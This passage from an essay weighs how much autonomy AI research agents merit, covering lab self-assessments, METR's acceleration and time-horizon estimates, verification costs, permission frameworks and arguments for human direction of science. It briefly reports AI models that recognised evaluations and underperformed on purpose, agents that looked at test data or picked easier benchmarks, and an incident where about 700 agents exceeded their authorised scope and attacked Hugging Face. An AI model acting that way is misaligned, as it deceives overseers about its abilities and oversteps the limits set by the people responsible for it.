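Chance also plays a large part in peer review. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If a mediocre paper had, say, a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted three would have a 49% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.8³), and a developer who submitted 20 would be almost certain of one. An acceptance therefore means little unless the developer reveals how many papers the system wrote and how many were submitted. For AI Scientist-v2, the number submitted is public.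 One of three papers was accepted, which shows that the system could produce an acceptable paper but not that it could do so reliably.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

The companies that build these agents have far more cases to draw on than any outside study. When OpenAI announced its automated "research intern" in September 2026, it defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition without choosing or framing the questions it works on.

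AI agents may not have to work alone either. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI rated the tasks with an AI classifier it had built and left out those whose outcome was unclear. The figure also combines different kinds of intervention, such as supplying a missing password and telling the agent that it is solving the wrong problem. Only the second would support the view that people are needed to frame the work.

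Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Its index uses Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 3 of 5, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify the problem, decide what to do, test a solution and put it to use with nobody involved.

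Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work had reached level 5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models assigned the ratings. At level 4, where Claude leads the work, a person still writes the high-level prompt, so people could still choose every question even if all the work were at that level.

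Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar progression among the company's staff. New employees fix faults that others have pointed out, experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. The closest figure for the most senior level comes from gentic.news's summary of the post. When a model and a researcher each picked the next step in a research session, the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the comparison was fair, this is evidence against the idea that AI lacks judgement, but choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing what the session should be about.

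### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

A laboratory's overall pace matters more than who does which task. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 found no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI.

An outside estimate in November was higher. METR, which ran the trial with software developers, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

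The two findings use different baselines, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is short of double. This estimate is rough because AI was already giving some help in the earlier period. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but disagrees about the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which it thinks the models may already have crossed.

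The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 if the models of all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate properly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the evidence could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

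Even if the doubling is real, METR's findings are closer to AI assisting researchers on a very large scale than to agents doing research alone. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model.

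### How long a task agents can finish

METR is better known for its time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines a model's 50% horizon as the time people need for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Because the horizon measures people's time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

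chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 0.6. The model then completes 84% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 64-hour tasks. Anyone who wants it to succeed 80% of the time has to keep to tasks of about 1.6 hours, a tenth of the headline figure.

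Fithian re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the curve fits imperfectly. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of its tasks. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed too few for a precise estimate. METR put its horizon at "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, according to the Anthropic post as reprinted by 53AI.

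Horizons on real research seem to be much shorter. OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October implies a 50% horizon of about three hours at most, even with newer models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. Which tasks researchers chose to hand over may explain part of the gap, but the gap also fits the contrast between the agents that had a score and those that didn't.

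A longer time horizon would not show that a model can frame questions, because somebody has to decide what counts as finishing a task before METR can time people on it. At the coffee-machine firm, listing the causes of a 1.2-million-euro drop in revenue has a typical completion time, but discovering that the firm hasn't lost any customers does not, since one analyst might come across the rentals within an hour and another might never look. An agent that handed in a better question instead of the list would fail the task. Long tasks do require an agent to set itself smaller questions, as in the Navier–Stokes proof, but only to reach a goal it was given.

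METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

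Designing an evaluation is much closer to framing a question than anything in the original collection, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and what counts as success. To judge how bad a result of zero is, we would need to know how many human proposals the same judges would find useful if they didn't know who wrote them.

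## How much autonomy the evidence supports

In 2026, AI agents could run hundreds of experiments without help but then turned them into a paper that experts rejected outright. It makes more sense to decide how much autonomy to give such a system separately for each part of the job, because it ran the experiments well enough to work unsupervised but wrote them up badly.

### Four permissions

Somebody who hands research to an AI system can give it permission to do any of four things:

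- choose the question
- frame it
- carry out the work
- accept the result, by deciding that it is good enough to publish or act on

A system can deserve one of these permissions without the others. Mathematicians let Lean accept proofs, though it doesn't pick problems. The search program in the astronomy pilot study found questions that researchers later took up, but it couldn't investigate them.

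Being able to do a task is also different from being allowed to do it unchecked. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes how one agent, with the same abilities and the same request, can work at five levels of autonomy depending on its user's role. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an agent's assessed abilities should inform, but not determine, how much autonomy it receives. Employers already treat people this way. A new accountant may be able to make a million-euro payment but still need a second signature.

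According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a reader can easily mistake a high score for evidence that a system should be allowed to work autonomously.

### What a missed mistake costs

A simple calculation shows what else matters besides ability. Let b be what a firm saves by using an agent, p the chance that the agent's result is wrong, and C the cost of acting on a wrong result. Using the agent without checks pays off if

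b > p × C

If a check costs k and catches a share d of the mistakes, using the agent with the check pays off if

b > k + p × (1 − d) × C

Suppose the coffee-machine firm's agent saves 400 euros of an analyst's time per task and is wrong 10% of the time. If a mistake in an internal sales summary costs 2,000 euros, the expected loss is 200 euros per task, so the firm can leave the agent unchecked. If the agent sets prices and a mistake costs 50,000 euros, the expected loss is 5,000 euros. Even an agent that was wrong only 1% of the time would lose 500 euros per task on average, more than it saves. But a 100-euro check that catches 95% of mistakes makes the original agent worth using, because the check and the remaining mistakes together cost an average of 100 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 50,000 = 350 euros per task.

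The agent's ability affects only p, the chance of a mistake, while verification affects d, the chance of catching it. Mistakes in framing are hard to catch. If the agent sets prices to maximise this quarter's sales while the firm cares about what customers spend over several years, its arithmetic will look fine. If a check catches only 10% of such mistakes, the expected cost is 4,600 euros.

C depends partly on whether somebody can undo the mistake. If the firm can restore the old prices within an hour, a wrong price may cost very little. For this reason, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls on an agent that sends an email than on one that drafts it.

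Autonomy is justified for some jobs even though mistakes are permanent. Stevance (2026), in *Computers can help us to do science*, describes her search for exploding stars, which stay visible for only days or weeks. Comparing one night's images from the ATLAS sky survey by eye would take her a year, so software has to sort them, even though astronomers can't go back to an explosion it wrongly discarded. The search would be impossible without the software, so the benefit of autonomy, b, is very large.

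In OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Tao says the amount of automation people can profitably use is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". The formula makes this more exact. If a laboratory can tolerate one missed mistake a month and its agent is wrong 10% of the time, it can use 10 results a month without checks, 100 with a check that catches 90% of mistakes, and 1,000 with one that catches 99%.

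That assumes checking keeps up with output. Tao warns that mathematicians who automate producing strategies but not verifying them will get hundreds of strategies they can't use. People also check less carefully when they are busy. In the economic model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), time limits push workers towards delegating more or verifying less. A laboratory that requires a person to approve every result may therefore have a much weaker check than its rules suggest.

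### How a system could earn a permission

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, turns similar considerations into a table. A manager rates how well defined a task is, how easy the output is to verify, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has done on that type of task. The table gives a tier of autonomy from 1 to 4. A well-defined, easily verified task with a mature record gets tier 4 if errors would be minor but only tier 2 if they would be serious. A poorly defined or hard-to-verify task never gets more than tier 1, however good the record. The tiers are a proposal, not an experimental result, and the four ratings don't include reversibility.

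The most useful part is the rule that an AI system can improve its record only through work at lower tiers, not through general ability. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) adds that the organisation should set the standard beforehand, such as requiring a hospital's agent to cut discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 episodes. Otherwise, no result could show that using the agent was a mistake.

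Building such a record can take a lot of work. If an agent completes n tasks and careful checks find no mistakes, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tasks without a mistake. An agent that prepares ten regional sales summaries a day could finish 300 in 30 working days. An institute that commissions ten policy reports a year would need 30 years, and the agent's developer would have replaced the model long before then. The institute would also need some way to tell which reports were wrong.

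An agent could therefore be excellent at framing policy questions without anyone being able to show it. Withholding permission to frame them would then reflect a lack of evidence rather than a known weakness. More intensive testing would help only up to a point, because language models have recognised that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed, in studies that Tomašev and colleagues cite.

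Liang and colleagues recommend different human oversight depending on how settled the work is. Where goals and criteria are stable, they would have people mainly verify the procedure, tools and intermediate results. Where experts dispute the evidence, people should compare it and keep considering minority views. In exploratory work, where the goals and criteria may be unstable, people should examine where an idea came from, what it assumes and how to test it. The team based this advice on published descriptions of systems and says it still needs testing in real workflows. But the advice makes sense, because nobody can measure what share of mistakes a check catches until people agree on what counts as a mistake.

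Allowing an AI agent to accept results requires an extra safeguard. The agent loses nothing if its report is wrong, so it should not be the only judge of its own work. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that where decision-makers don't bear much of the financial loss from their decisions, organisations survive by separating those who propose and carry out a decision from those who approve and monitor it. Small firms often manage without this separation because the owner who makes the decisions also bears the losses, but nobody can make an agent bear them.

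In *Agentic AI in Research*, Harvard's Kempner Institute tells its researchers to treat the results of fully autonomous work as leads to verify rather than findings to report. A separate AI reviewer, preferably built on a different model, could do some of the verifying.

### A proof, a drug target and a policy report

The table shows how these conditions might divide the permissions in three jobs.

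| | Proof checked in Lean | Drug-target search | Policy analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Agent, within a budget | People, with suggestions from the agent | People, with suggestions from the agent |
| Frame it | Agent, if a person reads the final statement | People, before the search | People, before the work and again if the data surprise them |
| Carry out the work | Agent | Agent on the computer; people approve laboratory work | Agent, with a record of its choices |
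| Accept the result | Lean, for correctness | People, after laboratory tests | People |

An agent looking for a proof can have the most freedom, because Lean checks the proof and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The agent can even choose which open problem to work on, because a bad choice uses up no more than its budget. A person still has to check the statement of the theorem.

When a proof isn't in Lean, mathematicians have to check it before they can accept it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the company's agent Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. A second component of Aletheia checks proofs in ordinary language, but it can also make mistakes. Tao said that mathematicians had no effective way to judge how new and interesting each proof in the challenge was.

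Terence Tao points out that AI can follow a goal too literally. Someone who asks for a proof may really want the examples, failures and links to other work that come from looking for one. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether it was worth having, so a Lean check should allow AI to work without human review only on correctness.

An AI agent can search the literature for drug targets, which are molecules in the body, usually proteins, that a drug could act on. It can also search for drugs that might act on those targets, and a laboratory can test its suggestions. Google DeepMind describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford University for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz picked two drugs, and the AI agent Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's picks helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked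 the scarring.

Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If the two successes had fallen among the five at random, both would have been Co-Scientist's picks 30% of the time. The result still supports letting an agent nominate candidates, because a bad nomination wastes only one laboratory test.

The agent's rejections need more attention than its nominations, because a laboratory will find out if a nominated target is useless, but nobody tests the rejected ones. When Co-Scientist rejected 107 of its 108 strategies against the cancer protein MYC, the best one could have been among them. A laboratory could estimate how often the agent rejects good candidates by testing a few of the rejected ones, chosen at random.

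Laboratory tests may also fail to expose a wrong framing. Tests on cells can show that a drug blocks scarring in a dish, but only a trial can show that patients get better. Mistakes become more expensive and harder to undo as a candidate moves from the computer to cells and then to people, so the agent should have less freedom at each stage. Drug companies already apply a version of this rule at the last stage. In R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, says that companies let nothing go directly from a language model to a regulator.

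Policy analysis is the hardest of the three jobs to delegate, though agents can do much of the work. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, 2026) describes a research team that used to spend months writing data-cleaning scripts and guides for human annotators. The team now spends weeks or days writing prompts and validating the output, but people still decide which data to include.

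*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses a question of this kind as its example: what has been the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022? Suppose a labour department asks this to decide whether to pay for retraining. An agent could measure total output, wages or the number of young people in work. Spending on data centres could raise output in a year when young programmers can't find jobs, so a report that measured output could find a gain while one that measured youth employment found a loss, even though both had correct figures.

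Checking the framing at the start should work much better here than checking only the finished report. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 of 100 such reports use a measure that doesn't fit the decision. An official who asks beforehand what the report is for, and what each measure would leave out, might catch 12 of them and miss eight. An official who sees only the finished reports might catch four and miss 16, because she would judge each report by the measure it uses.

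Nobody seems to have measured the real shares, but the consultants' brand case suggests the same thing, since graders there gave high marks to well-presented wrong answers. A finished report can also omit how the agent got its result. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes systems that looked at test data during training and picked easier benchmarks. A policy agent could similarly try several starting years and report only the one that gave the most striking result. To catch this, the official would need a record of everything the agent tried.

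A check at the start can't catch everything either. The coffee-machine analyst found the rentals only after she had begun, so an agent should stop and ask when the data don't fit the agreed framing. A late check is also more useful when redoing the work takes little effort. The agent could write the report three times, once each for output, wages and young people's jobs, and the official could see how much the conclusion depends on the measure. She would still be comparing only framings that somebody had thought of. Bashir Al-Hashimi and Nick Jennings, who help lead two British universities, suggest in Times Higher Education that researchers ask a language model to list its assumptions and then reverse each one, which might produce a few more framings.

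Letting a second AI system accept the report would be risky when experts disagree about the criteria. Liang and colleagues cite a test in which models compared two papers for novelty. Adding the authors' affiliations could bias the models toward the paper from a top university. An AI reviewer of policy reports with the same bias would favour those that cite famous institutions.

### Steady in judgement, correctable in action

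Advocates of close human direction argue that AI systems should have little autonomy because they give way under pressure, and for some jobs this holds. An agent that yields to anyone is unsafe to leave unsupervised where outsiders can reach it. If the coffee-machine firm's agent reads incoming email, a supplier could keep insisting on a false invoice until the agent pays. An agent looking for a Lean proof runs no such risk, because nobody argues with it and Lean would reject a bad proof anyway. Yielding does the most harm in an agent allowed to accept results, because a reviewer who passes whatever the author insists on is useless.

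Some models rarely gave way in the pressure experiments, but that doesn't qualify them for autonomy. Suppose an agent is ordering thousands of coffee machines because of a wrong forecast, and the director tells it to stop without explaining why. If the agent treated this as mere pressure, it would keep ordering. A system that never yields is hard to correct, and the people in charge can't always persuade it in time.

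An agent can avoid both faults by basing its judgement on evidence while still following instructions from people with the authority to give them. A civil servant may advise a minister against a policy in writing and then carry it out. Likewise, if the director told the agent to leave the rentals out of a report, it would leave them out and note that it had done so on his instruction. If somebody asked what caused the drop in sales, it would still answer that customers had rented.

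An AI agent shouldn't defer equally to every instruction. Orders to stop, undo something or hand the work back rarely do harm, so the agent should normally obey them at once. An order to pay money or delete records can do a lot of harm, so the agent should confirm who sent it. It should refuse to write that no customers rented machines when some did, because that would be lying. Even stopping can be dangerous halfway through a chemical reaction, so the laboratory has to decide in advance how to stop safely.

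Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. If every agent in a chain of delegation has a wide zone, a misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to verify it, even if the request breaks no rule, but they warn that sycophancy may make agents reluctant to do so. An agent that asked about everything would save no time, so it should ask only when a mistake would probably do more harm than the interruption.

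The pressure experiments don't show whether current models can keep their judgement separate from their actions. To find out, experimenters could order an agent to act against its own conclusion and see whether it obeys and whether it still reports that conclusion. They should ask for its conclusion again later, since the agent might gradually start to defend what it had done.

Autonomy requires more than competence. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 700 agents taking a test went beyond their authorised scope and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

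### Where working scientists draw the line

For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, the research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences about what they would let agents do. Many welcomed help with time-consuming work such as processing data, writing code and documenting procedures.

The scientists were more reluctant to let agents accept results. Several checked AI answers against the original publications because they worried about subtle errors and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured idea. Ai2 concludes that, besides checking the answer, scientists need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and which files it opened. Ai2 groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. An agent that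 produces a correct result could therefore still be unacceptable, for instance if it had read confidential data about study participants.

The scientists disagreed about which limits to place on AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about using AI to review other people's unpublished work. A political scientist objected to restrictions on what AI may discuss, because they could obstruct research into political violence.

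Ai2 calls the study exploratory and not representative. All the participants were in the United States and came from a network Ai2 built through earlier surveys. Ai2 also makes AI tools for scientists. The interviews show what scientists want, which is poor evidence of what agents can do, since the biologist, for example, may be turning down good ideas.

Some of the preferences had nothing to do with how well an agent performs. Automating a familiar procedure might save an experienced scientist time, but a trainee might learn more by doing it herself. A laboratory could therefore have good reason to let the scientist use an agent for a task and ask the trainee to do it by hand.

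## Reasons to keep human direction even if AI is better

Most of the reasons for supervising AI agents in 2026 would weaken if the agents made fewer mistakes or people could catch them more easily. Some scientists and philosophers think people should direct research even then. When they call people "necessary", they mean that people ought to do a step of research whatever AI can do. That claim needs separate justification, and acting on it has drawbacks.

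### An oracle that never explains

Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University, make the most detailed case for keeping human direction in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026). They assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than researchers at the core tasks of science, so that their argument still holds as models improve. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People would be right to use its vaccine, but nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

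The argument has four premises.

1. One indispensable aim of science is that people understand the world, and correct answers alone don't achieve it.
2. A community has to hold this understanding together, because no single person can grasp everything.
3. The understanding has to last, so each generation must pass on the skills behind it.
4. Human ends and values determine which understanding is worth pursuing and what a result means for people.

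The first three premises lead to the condition that researchers may hand a task to AI only if people in their field could still explain, defend and argue against the results without the AI's help, and would not lose the skills to do so. The fourth leads to the condition that accountable people continue to judge which questions matter and what findings mean.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which philosophers dispute. On a rival account, science progresses whenever it accumulates knowledge, so the oracle's answers would count as progress even if nobody understood them. Heidari and Mohseni reply that understanding is valuable in itself, that it lets people notice and correct failures, and that a society can't govern itself if it can't contest what it relies on. They accept that the second reason would be weaker if people could verify that AI was reliable and aligned with their aims.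 The other two would remain, but they are value judgements that someone who cares only about cures could reject.

AlphaFold predicts protein structures without explaining the physics of folding. Walker (2025) notes in *The Death Of The Scientist* that it works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids found in life on Earth, but would need more data for proteins made from the hundreds found in meteorites. Someone who understood the physics might be able to predict where AlphaFold would become unreliable.

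### Choosing a question under the test

Heidari and Mohseni apply their test to eight stages of research. In the first, which includes choosing a question and forming hypotheses, AI may propose any number of ideas. But a named researcher must be accountable for each question pursued, give reasons for choosing it, and have real authority to reject what the AI proposed. They require this because nobody can observe whether a researcher chose a question or simply took the first one on an AI's list. The researcher should also have read and understood the work on which the question rests.

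An agent at the coffee-machine firm could therefore propose dropping the director's question about lost sales and asking instead what a customer is worth over the life of a machine. The analyst would have to explain, without the agent's help, why the new question was better and what evidence would count against it. The firm's managers would have to decide whether long-term value was their goal. This test is less strict than the common view, because AI can originate a frame as long as people can judge it and answer for it.

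Heidari wrote the paper's thesis, outline and first draft without AI. She discloses that Claude then recommended building the framework on a single principle, identified four of the main objections and suggested the wording of the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. A model therefore did a fair amount of the framing in a paper that argues for human direction. Under the paper's own test, this is acceptable if she and Mohseni can defend the result.

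### Who should set the scientific roadmap

*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, January 2025) presents arguments about language models from four groups of scientists. Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind and Samuel Gershman of Harvard wrote that however capable AI becomes, people should still decide which problems to work on and understand the answers. They want people to choose the problems because scientific priorities change along with moral views. For example, scientists no longer treat homosexuality as a disorder or study genetics through the lens of eugenics, and they have restricted experiments on animals. An AI system might serve the values of a given time well, but Botvinick and Gershman don't want it to govern how those values change.

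Eric Schulz and five colleagues disagreed. If an AI system had repeatedly picked fruitful topics, they saw no reason to stop it from choosing more, provided it followed ethical and legal guidelines. They argued that scientists often can't tell beforehand which direction will succeed, so they should take any help they can get.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. A track record shows which topics produce results, but somebody first has to decide which results count as fruitful. Suppose an AI system picks cancer projects that yield twice as many effective drugs per euro as the projects people pick. That is a good reason to let it choose among cancer projects, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between cancer and malaria. Even among cancer projects, the system might favour common cancers over rare ones, which is a decision about whose illness matters more.

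Botvinick and Gershman replied that only people can currently be accountable for such decisions. They think treating an AI as a real collaborator would mean accepting it as a kind of person, who might then say it would rather study something else. Accountability is a reason not to give AI the final authority, but it is a weaker reason for people to pick every topic, since a laboratory can hold somebody accountable for letting the AI pick.

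Heidari and Mohseni would want people to deliberate even if an AI system knew their values perfectly, because deliberation forms values as well as revealing them. They argue that announcing an AI's prediction of an election winner would not replace the vote, even if the prediction were certain. The comparison fits national research priorities better than a laboratory's next experiment, and they would let people delegate many routine choices. Their argument also gives little support to the present system, in which scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected. If a choice gets its authority from public deliberation, the public should have more say than it does now, and AI that collects people's preferences could help.

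### Proofs that teach mathematicians little

Mathematicians already have something like the oracle. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. According to The Indian Express, a preprint has since argued that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. If so, someone who mastered all 166 pages of the paper might still not know how the Lean proof works.

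On 11 September, three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint statement. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes them as calling the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. One signatory, Terence Tao, had long encouraged mathematicians to use AI. He had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before the statement, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

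In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao described open problems as "lighthouses", which guide explorers but are not their destinations. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, so an AI system that reaches the solution quickly may prevent the exploration that made the problem valuable. He said further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone is harmful to the field's long-term health.

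Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, tells a story that supports Tao but also limits his argument. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes and took the differences between neighbouring ones, then the differences between those:

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
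| Differences | 1, 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 6, 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6, 6 |

Gowers discovered that taking differences between successive nth powers, then differences between those differences, and so on, always leads to a row of the constant n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He never proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he later met it in class. He didn't know that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. A solved problem can still teach somebody who works on it without looking up the answer.

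Once an AI has solved a problem, professionals have little incentive to try it themselves, because the credit goes to whoever is first. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, puts some of the blame on mathematicians. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that universities and journals have always rewarded papers and results, and he finds it strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently.

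Gowers declined to sign mainly because he doesn't think all mathematicians share one primary goal. Some, including him, want understanding chiefly as a means of solving problems. Heidari and Mohseni's view allows for this, since they call understanding one indispensable aim among several. But their principle then doesn't specify how to weigh understanding against the other aims, so a mathematician couldn't use it to choose between ten unexplained theorems and three explained ones.

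### Whether understanding can come later

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in the other response that understanding can come after the result. A "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret an AI proof, but the same is true of some human work, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. The Navier–Stokes proof so far supports his argument. The complaint that people had learned almost nothing from it was fair in September, but it was less fair by December, after two specialists had written a more readable version and others had worked out why the construction needs its outside force.

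Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding can come second. They distinguish verified findings, which people have checked by accepted methods, from understood ones, which people can also explain and contest. Their worry is the pace. OpenAI's October release still contained 719 manuscripts after the first withdrawals. If each took two specialists three months to understand, the whole collection would need

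719 × 2 × 0.25 ≈ 360 years of work

Most of the manuscripts are probably easier than the Navier–Stokes proof, and several hundred mathematicians could do the work in a year if they did little else. They couldn't keep up if a company published such a collection every month.

To manage the gap, Heidari and Mohseni want papers to state when nobody can explain an AI-found result and when an argument relies on one. They also want funders to pay people to explain such results, starting with those that would do the most harm if wrong or that many other results depend on. Such dependence caused problems in the October release, where a sign error in one manuscript invalidated a construction that two others used, and OpenAI withdrew all three.

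AI could also do some of the explaining. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) calls science "the art of explaining nature to humans" and asks how to build a machine that can make discoveries and explain them. The risk is what Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett call illusions of understanding in a 2024 *Nature* article cited by Heidari and Mohseni. A scientist who reads a fluent explanation may feel that she understands a result when she can only repeat the explanation. Her colleagues could test this by changing one condition and asking her to predict the result without the AI. Heidari and Mohseni rely on similar existing checks, such as qualifying examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers.

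### Judgement that people learn by doing the work

Another argument for keeping people involved is that judging an AI system's ideas takes expertise, which people have mostly gained by doing the work that AI now does. If beginners delegate that work, few people may eventually be able to judge it. El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos* reports that the Fields medallists make a version of this argument. Years of training used to produce both answers and people who could ask new questions, but AI can now produce the answers directly.

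The loss would be slow to appear. Suppose a field has 200 people who can judge its AI's results. Each works for 40 years, so every year five retire and five newly trained people replace them. If the field starts training only three a year, it will have 190 judges after five years, but only 120 after 40. By the time anyone noticed the shortage, it could take decades to repair.

There is good reason to worry that relying on AI will keep trainees from gaining skills, but little direct evidence that experienced researchers will lose theirs. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which people learned to use a new programming library. AI help didn't save them significant time, and it left them with a weaker grasp of the concepts and worse at finding errors, a skill close to what judging AI work requires. They also cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), whose title, *Generative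 AI without guardrails can harm learning*, suggests that the harm depends on how teachers or developers set up the AI. Both studies are about people failing to gain a skill, not experts losing one. An *Economist* article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, cites a 2011 study which found that people used search engines as an external memory, but remembering fewer facts doesn't necessarily make someone a worse judge.

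The same article notes that earlier fears about new tools, from writing to electronic calculators, usually proved unfounded. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when people stopped doing a task by hand, others, such as toolmakers and specialists, still understood it, and users still judged the results. AI can take over the task, the checking and the criticism at once. This distinguishes AI from a calculator, but it doesn't prove that people must do the old work to learn judgement. They might learn it by judging AI ideas and quickly finding out which ones succeed. They couldn't learn this way in fields where results take years, so practice without AI matters most there.

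Heidari and Mohseni recommend that trainees do the skill-building parts of research without AI until senior colleagues consider them competent. This seems a sensible precaution given how long a shortage would last. But a trainee who follows the advice will probably publish less than one who ignores it, so universities would have to stop rewarding people for how many papers they publish.

### When waiting costs lives

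Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and research run entirely by AI would find a cure a year sooner than research that people can follow. Insisting on human understanding would result in about 10,000 more deaths.

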